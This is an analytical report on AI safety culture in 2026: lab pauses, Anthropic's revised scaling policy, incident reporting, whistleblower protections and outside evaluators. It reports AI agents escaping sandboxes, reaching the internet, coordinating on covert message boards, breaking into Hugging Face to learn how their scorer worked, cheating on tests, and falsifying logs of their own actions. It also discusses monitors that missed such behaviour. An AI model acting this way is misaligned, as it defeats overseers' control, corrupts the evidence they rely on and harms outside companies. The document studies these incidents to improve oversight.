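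OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. In a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring did detect it, but neither assumption covered stopping the run after detection, which was the step that went most wrong. If this was a highest-priority alert, the August rule required staff to pause the run within half an hour. The rule was only a few weeks old and had evidently not yet become a habit.

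The guidelines of September 28, published during this pause, would not have been enough either. They call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an alert, but in this case someone acknowledged it within three minutes. A better rule would continue the countdown to the automatic pause until someone had either stopped the run or shown that the alarm was false.

OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned to start again with more alignment training. On October 23, it announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains how the company strengthened containment. AI agents that OpenAI set to attack its own defences found weaknesses in almost all of the services it had left connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026).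 OpenAI fixed the software, tightened the network and warned its suppliers. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and plans to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

The rules OpenAI published on November 18 cover three stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

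A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every job that runs a model on the company's research computers, and that output stops if the system itself fails, so a broken switch no longer leaves the model running. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. In September, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person knew about the alert, and a faster system doesn't help someone who is unsure whether she is allowed to use it.

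These pauses were too short to extend the window much. They were useful mainly because OpenAI found faults it would otherwise have missed and its managers practised stopping. They also did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, a company that makes no progress for a month falls behind by only about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score.

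### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had been one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central commitment was to pause development and release if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures.

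Anthropic (2026) announced a new version on February 24 that no longer contained this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. The risk reports are due every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders can now see more of the company's reasoning, but the company can publish a candid, alarming risk report on time and still continue development.

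Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The industry had also not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

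The argument against pausing alone is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A company that paused for two years would fall about 28 points behind on Epoch AI's index, and by then its caution would have little effect on the most capable models. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 showed that a leading developer can pause alone for a few weeks. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for, say, one month while it investigated, and made only longer pauses depend on what its rivals did.

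Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such promise by an AI company worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The test proposed by Barkett and colleagues also counts against the revision, because the company explained the weaker wording by citing competitors and missing laws rather than new evidence that pausing was unnecessary. The external reviews and regular reports count in its favour, though they would count for more if a bad enough report obliged the company to act.

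### How a rule becomes a norm

Staff learn what a rule means by watching what happens when following it costs the company money. If an engineer stops an expensive run over an alarm that turns out to be false, and her manager thanks her, her colleagues will hesitate less to stop a run themselves. After several such cases, new employees pick up the habit from colleagues, and few need to look up the policy.

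A rough calculation shows how much one overruled stop can damage staff's trust in managers. Suppose a new engineer has no idea whether managers will support someone who stops a run. A simple statistical rule estimates the chance at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after managers have supported s out of n stops. If managers have supported both of two stops, the estimate is 75%. If they overrule the third, it falls to 60%, and they must support the next three to bring it back to 75%, which takes eighteen months at two stops a year. Realistic drills, which OpenAI's original 2023 framework included, would give staff more chances to learn, but staff may doubt that managers would act the same way with a product launch at stake.

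Rewriting a rule when it becomes inconvenient can do more harm than overruling one person, because it affects every later case. Employees learn that the company will change a rule when it is hard to follow. The next time a model nears a threshold, a researcher may spend the week arguing about its wording instead of preparing the safeguards.

Companies still have to revise their rules. OpenAI now considers its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, outdated for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic lists three further revisions of its policy between April and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. The Navy changed its submarine certification criterion many times without weakening the programme, because being behind schedule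 was still not grounds for certifying a submarine. A company could similarly protect its rules by applying any looser version only to models it has not begun training.

Norms can also spread between companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he has found that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If norms do spread this way, weaker ones can spread too, and rivals will have noticed that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

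### Can good procedure make up for missing alignment?

In December 2026, Mowshowitz criticised what he calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the idea that well-run, moderately cautious companies can reduce AI risks to an acceptable level. He grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. A company can follow every procedure and still build a misaligned model if nobody knows how to build an aligned one.

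Procedures work best when people survive the failures and learn from them. Suppose containment stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts. This is useful if an escape leads to an embarrassing report and a software fix. But if a single escape by a superintelligent model would be irreversible, containment has to stop every attempt, and the chance of stopping 100 independent attempts in a row is only about 37% (0.99^100). Containment would probably also become less reliable as models became more capable. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so its procedures will increasingly depend on the alignment of the models that carry them out.

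Safety procedures do not have to replace alignment if they can stop a company from going ahead without it. An honest safety case for training a superintelligent model would need evidence that the model was aligned or that people could contain it. Nobody can currently supply that evidence, so reviewers would have to refuse to approve the training. Good procedures also make technical progress more useful, since a better training method doesn't help if a hurried team skips it.

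This reply is sound, but it requires companies to accept a refusal for as long as the evidence is missing. OpenAI's pauses did not test whether a company would do that. Both times, OpenAI had a fairly clear list of repairs, such as closing a network gap, and could finish enough of them in weeks. Nobody has such a list for alignment, so a company that stopped over alignment could not tell its investors or staff when work would resume. Anthropic's old policy at least committed it to stop in that situation, but the new one mostly does not.

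At the end of November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and that common rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where the threshold would be and how a company would pass the check.

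## Reporting incidents and protecting dissent

Managers cannot stop a dangerous test they don't know about. A warning sign leads to change only if somebody notices it and reports it without fear, an investigator with enough access finds the cause, the company shares the finding, and people start working differently. Any of these steps can fail. An engineer may mistake a strange log entry for an ordinary bug, or keep quiet because the last colleague who raised a concern missed a promotion. An investigator may see only the records the company chose to hand over. Lawyers may keep the findings secret, and a team that reads them may rewrite its checklist but carry on as before.

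If each of the five steps works four times in five, only about a third of warnings lead to a change (0.8^5 is 0.33). Three separate warnings about the same problem would raise the chance of a change to about 70%, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. OpenAI had three warnings in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and none prevented the attack.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

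Most of the agents involved were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into practice software. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message board |
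| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents that were exchanging messages during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
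| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face passwords and keys that the agents had collected | They stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack |

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, more than six weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

In May the messages looked almost harmless. An agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether another agent had it. Someone who saw the note could easily have taken it for a curiosity, although the internet access should have worried them more. By late June the signs were clearer, but a person with the right information still let the test continue.

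The responders on July 5 treated the problem as a security fault and made sensible repairs. They closed the route the agents had used, withdrew their credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. But these repairs did not address the agents' readiness to look for another way out, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. An alignment researcher would have asked why the agents were trying to get out, as well as the security engineer's usual question of how they did it. OpenAI now acknowledges that recognising such behaviour can take expertise from several teams. In this case each team saw only part of the behaviour, which is what Barkett and colleagues mean by structural secrecy.

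The missed warning may also have made the later attack more likely. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that, during a training run that contributed to this model, agents had increasingly communicated without authorisation and tried to cheat by probing the systems around them. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. If someone had halted the work in May, OpenAI could have fixed the training as well as the leak.

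OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents that its staff used, but not of the models in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible but probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if people respond to it well, as the events of June 27 show.

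### Two reports on one incident

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details, and OpenAI promised a technical report overseen by its board's safety committee, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published the report on August 26, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. It says the agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and began to adopt each other's goals. One agent had doubts about attacking an outside company but went ahead after another posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

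OpenAI said much less about its staff. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote "should have". It promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These are the right things to fix, but they do not explain why people who saw the warnings acted as they did. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. He also writes that staff decided in May not to escalate the information. OpenAI's account does not go that far, and it remains possible that the team did not realise there was anything to escalate. The difference matters because better training could fix a failure to recognise danger, whereas a decision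 to stay quiet would point to pressure or fear.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also explained the motive more clearly. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

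The investigators also found that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the team examined contained small falsified passages, apparently as experiments. Plane crash investigators can usually trust that nobody has altered the flight recorder. AI companies will need records that their models cannot access, or the next investigation may start from false evidence.

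METR worked under tight limits:

- OpenAI set the period to examine, June 26 to July 13, which left out the sighting in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.
- The team had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
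- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.
- The records were so long that the team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack, and as an analyst it made errors and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing.

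The team was originally going to spend only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and provided far more complete records for the last visit. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public might have received a confident but mistaken account.

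Jackson and Ford mainly object that OpenAI, whose models escaped, chose the investigators and decided what they could see. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in next time. It openly acknowledged that this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR and extending its access. But nobody outside OpenAI has publicly examined what its staff knew and why they carried on, which is the part of the incident that most concerns safety culture.

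According to The Decoder, METR has said that a fuller inquiry would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs if possible and check whether the company's planned fixes would address the causes. That could take weeks or months. To learn how people responded, an investigator would need to talk to the team that saw the message board in May and the staff who were on call on June 27. Useful questions include whom they told, whether they knew of a rule that applied, and what they expected to happen if they stopped the test and turned out to be wrong.

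### Anthropic's incidents and its change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure soon led Anthropic to discover incidents of its own. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching their records. By July 24 it had found the three break-ins by Claude that it disclosed on July 30. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. The warning passed between direct competitors in days, whereas before aviation had a national reporting system, pilots at one airline could die of a mistake that another airline already knew about.

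The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed until the search. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and not acted on them, whereas Anthropic's staff had seen none, because the company generally reviewed only a sample of these tests after they had finished.

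In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's instructions had said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, a partner had left the connection open, and Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real systems as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and called the behaviour misaligned. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

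Anthropic changed its mind after researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and made the evidence that the systems were real more obvious. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been reassured in July that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that case, the model usually continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck.

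This shows why an investigation shouldn't end with the first plausible cause. If Anthropic had kept to its July account, it would have fixed the network settings and felt reassured about the model. The September work also showed that some of Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

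Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic still chose the investigator, but these terms could let METR examine the human decisions that it could not examine at OpenAI.

Anthropic's own record of handling warnings is mixed. In February 2026, its staff noticed a model in training writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer", and the company discarded three days of training to remove the behavior. By spring, new training tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them. Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more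 than 10% of its tasks for problems. It now intends to make warnings harder to dismiss.

OpenAI has also changed some practices. In July, an alert exposed the agents eleven days after they returned to the internet. In the September escape, the alert came within 15 minutes, but the shutdown that followed was slow.

### From exit agreements to whistleblower laws

Nothing that OpenAI or METR has published suggests that anyone stayed silent in May or June out of fear. Fear was central to an earlier dispute. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, believing he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI said that it had never taken back such shares and would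 not do so, and it released former employees from the promise.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI, resigned the same month. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who went public after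 other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

California has since made part of this law through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from using contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to come from illegal activity, which addresses the letter's main complaint. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to their directors every quarter.

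These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the message board while fixing a server might not qualify. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. In May 2026, few people would have said that agents asking each other for files posed such a risk. Other laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but a near miss often involves nothing illegal.

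The monthly updates are too slow for an emergency. The break-in began two weeks after the June 27 alert, so an employee who had used such a channel that day might not have received her first update until the break-in was over. The channel suits a dispute that has lasted months, such as whether a company is quietly ignoring its own safety framework. When a live run looks wrong, employees need a phone number and someone with the authority to stop the run.

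In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities, and the European AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and former staff, but it covers breaches of the law rather than dangers in general. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer could dismiss her under American law.

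OpenAI has published a policy for raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic has promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders can't see whether anyone uses these channels or what happens to those who do. A company could publish, without identifying anyone, how many concerns it received, how quickly it answered them and how many led to a change.

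### Staff dissent in 2026

People have continued to leave over safety. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it is to act on one's values, including inside the company. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, left over its agreement with the Pentagon, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons deserved more deliberation. Two departures from companies with thousands of employees are weak evidence about the rest of the staff, and neither person objected to a specific failure in testing.

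Unease grew after the July incident. In August, a source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In September, the Financial Times reported a rift inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers also told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

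The most serious account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was published on November 24. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

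OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. The year's testing incidents support Anthropic's point about internal models, which is a reason to restrict training and internal use as well as release. Amodei has since promised not to speed up training and release until Anthropic is confident enough in its models' safety, and not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

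Open disagreement can be a good sign, because engineers who see a danger and say nothing are worse for safety than engineers who argue. But when employees take their worries to a reporter, it may be because nobody inside the company would listen. The Axios story fits both explanations. Its sources' anonymity is little evidence of a poor safety culture, because almost any company would forbid employees to discuss unreleased models with a journalist. Two dozen sources also don't show how common their view is, since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

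Staff seem freer to voice general worries than they were in 2024. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, spoke publicly about the risks in September under their own names. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had already signed an open letter calling for coordinated pacing. Shortly after Hubinger's statement, Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down. Hubinger may not have prompted the essay, but its publication suggests that Anthropic does not silence its researchers.

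An outsider could test whether the internal channels work by tracing some of the concerns that staff raised over the past year. For each one, they could check whether the employee raised it inside the company before going elsewhere, whether someone with the power to act gave a reasoned answer while it could still make a difference, whether the concern ever delayed a test or release, and whether the employee is still there and doing well. They could also count the false alarms. If almost every recorded concern turned out to be justified, staff are probably waiting until they are certain before they speak up, and the company will hear about many dangers too late.

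Good reporting channels would not settle the argument that Axios described. In May, information did not reach the people who needed it, and clearer escalation rules can fix that. By November, executives at both companies almost certainly knew that some of their researchers wanted training to stop, and had decided to continue. A hotline would not help with that, and whistleblower laws protect people who object but give them no say in the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that safety may slow them down. It would be stronger evidence that they are listening if one of them kept a finished model off the market and stopped using it internally because its own staff thought it was unsafe.

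## Outside evaluators, audits and public scores

If an AI company held back a finished model because its staff thought it was unsafe, the public would have only the company's word for the reason. A careless company can publish the same reassuring account as a careful one, so outsiders have to check the company's actual habits. Outsiders also find faults that insiders have missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic, with a similar result.

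People also behave differently when an outsider can see them. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically tracked the use of hand-cleaning dispensers in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The auditor would therefore have badly overestimated how often staff normally cleaned their hands. An inspector who visits an AI company for a week has the same problem. One who works there all year will probably see more ordinary conduct, and any improvement she causes is more likely to last.

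### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. In November, he proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law.

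Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to the announcement, embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. An evaluator who attends a launch meeting can see whether a researcher's objection gets a real answer, which a published policy would not show.

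A second arrangement followed on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them.

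The first results came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

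Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had relied only on the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access can give evaluators better grounds for their conclusions but make those conclusions harder for readers to check.

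Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against asking the public to rely on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The November assessment falls well short of that standard. Some of the secrecy may be justified, though, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could accelerate the race.

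Even with the redactions, the public learned something new from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was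 to a doubling.

### Who pays, and who can say no

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes fairly close to this because it is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Accenture is further from it, because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and so benefits when customers trust the models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. If much of Anthropic's share goes to Accenture, Accenture could put a valuable contract at risk by writing a harsh report. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support it.

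Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors can be captured, meaning they come to see things the way the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One employee described seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

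Stronger evidence comes from banks that state and federal supervisors take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule, which let Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often, and bank failures were more common in states whose own supervisors were more lenient. AI companies could copy the rotation by having a second team assess the same company without seeing the first team's conclusions until it had written its own. A large difference between their conclusions would be a warning that one team had become too friendly with the company or had missed something.

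In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

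Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, since Anthropic can end its access. The objection about independence is also reasonable, but METR has shown that it will criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Embedded evaluators are therefore useful as witnesses, but a company could still ignore them unless a regulator or its board acts on what they report.

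### Audits

An embedded evaluator watches the work as it happens, while an auditor checks a company against a standard and gives an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The paper recommends this as a minimum for all frontier developers.
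- **Level 2** gives auditors more private information and has them examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. It is also not yet feasible.

Auditors could interview staff and inspect models' inner workings, training processes, the company's allocation of computing power and records of its decisions. The board, executives and some regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or redacted version. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions stopped being true. For example, an audit of a model without internet access would lapse once the model was connected.

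*Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors assess culture in periodic, thorough reviews, because culture changes more slowly than software. It would also require new reviews after serious incidents, and these should include culture. An auditor could pick an alert from the previous month and separately interview the engineer who saw it, her manager and the person who closed it. If their accounts differ, or nobody remembers the alert, the auditor has learned something about the culture that she could not have learned by reading the escalation policy.

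Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private firms to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, plants received a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the fees, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. AI safety is much harder to measure than pollution, but AI companies could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign their auditors.

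*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends exploring other ways to pay auditors, requiring them to disclose financial ties, and imposing waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. These rules are sensible, but they could worsen the shortage of auditors. Someone who can find a flaw in a frontier company's training process could probably get a job there, so a long waiting period would discourage her from becoming an auditor. The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that regulates the auditors of American public companies. Several of its contributors work for organisations that could do such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant expertise.

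The shortage dates back to at least 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) says the company expected this to be simple but had to provide full-time scientific and engineering help, which took people away from its own tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later stated that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

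METR has grown since then, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it takes time to turn money into experienced staff. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups are "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to keep up with new models and developers' safety claims. Demand for their work will rise further, because companies that signed the White House's September accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

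### What a public score can measure

Anyone can score a company's published promises without its permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. It gave a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact mistake. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

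Most companies scored very low on risk culture. Seven companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. However, a company could score well for a well-written policy even if nobody read it.

Companies may also change their written promises. Anthropic led the ranking in December 2025, and two months later it withdrew its central promise to pause. Scores can still expose such changes, because weaker wording should lower a company's score the next time someone applies the same criteria. Promises also have some legal force in California, which can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but this gives companies a reason to promise less.

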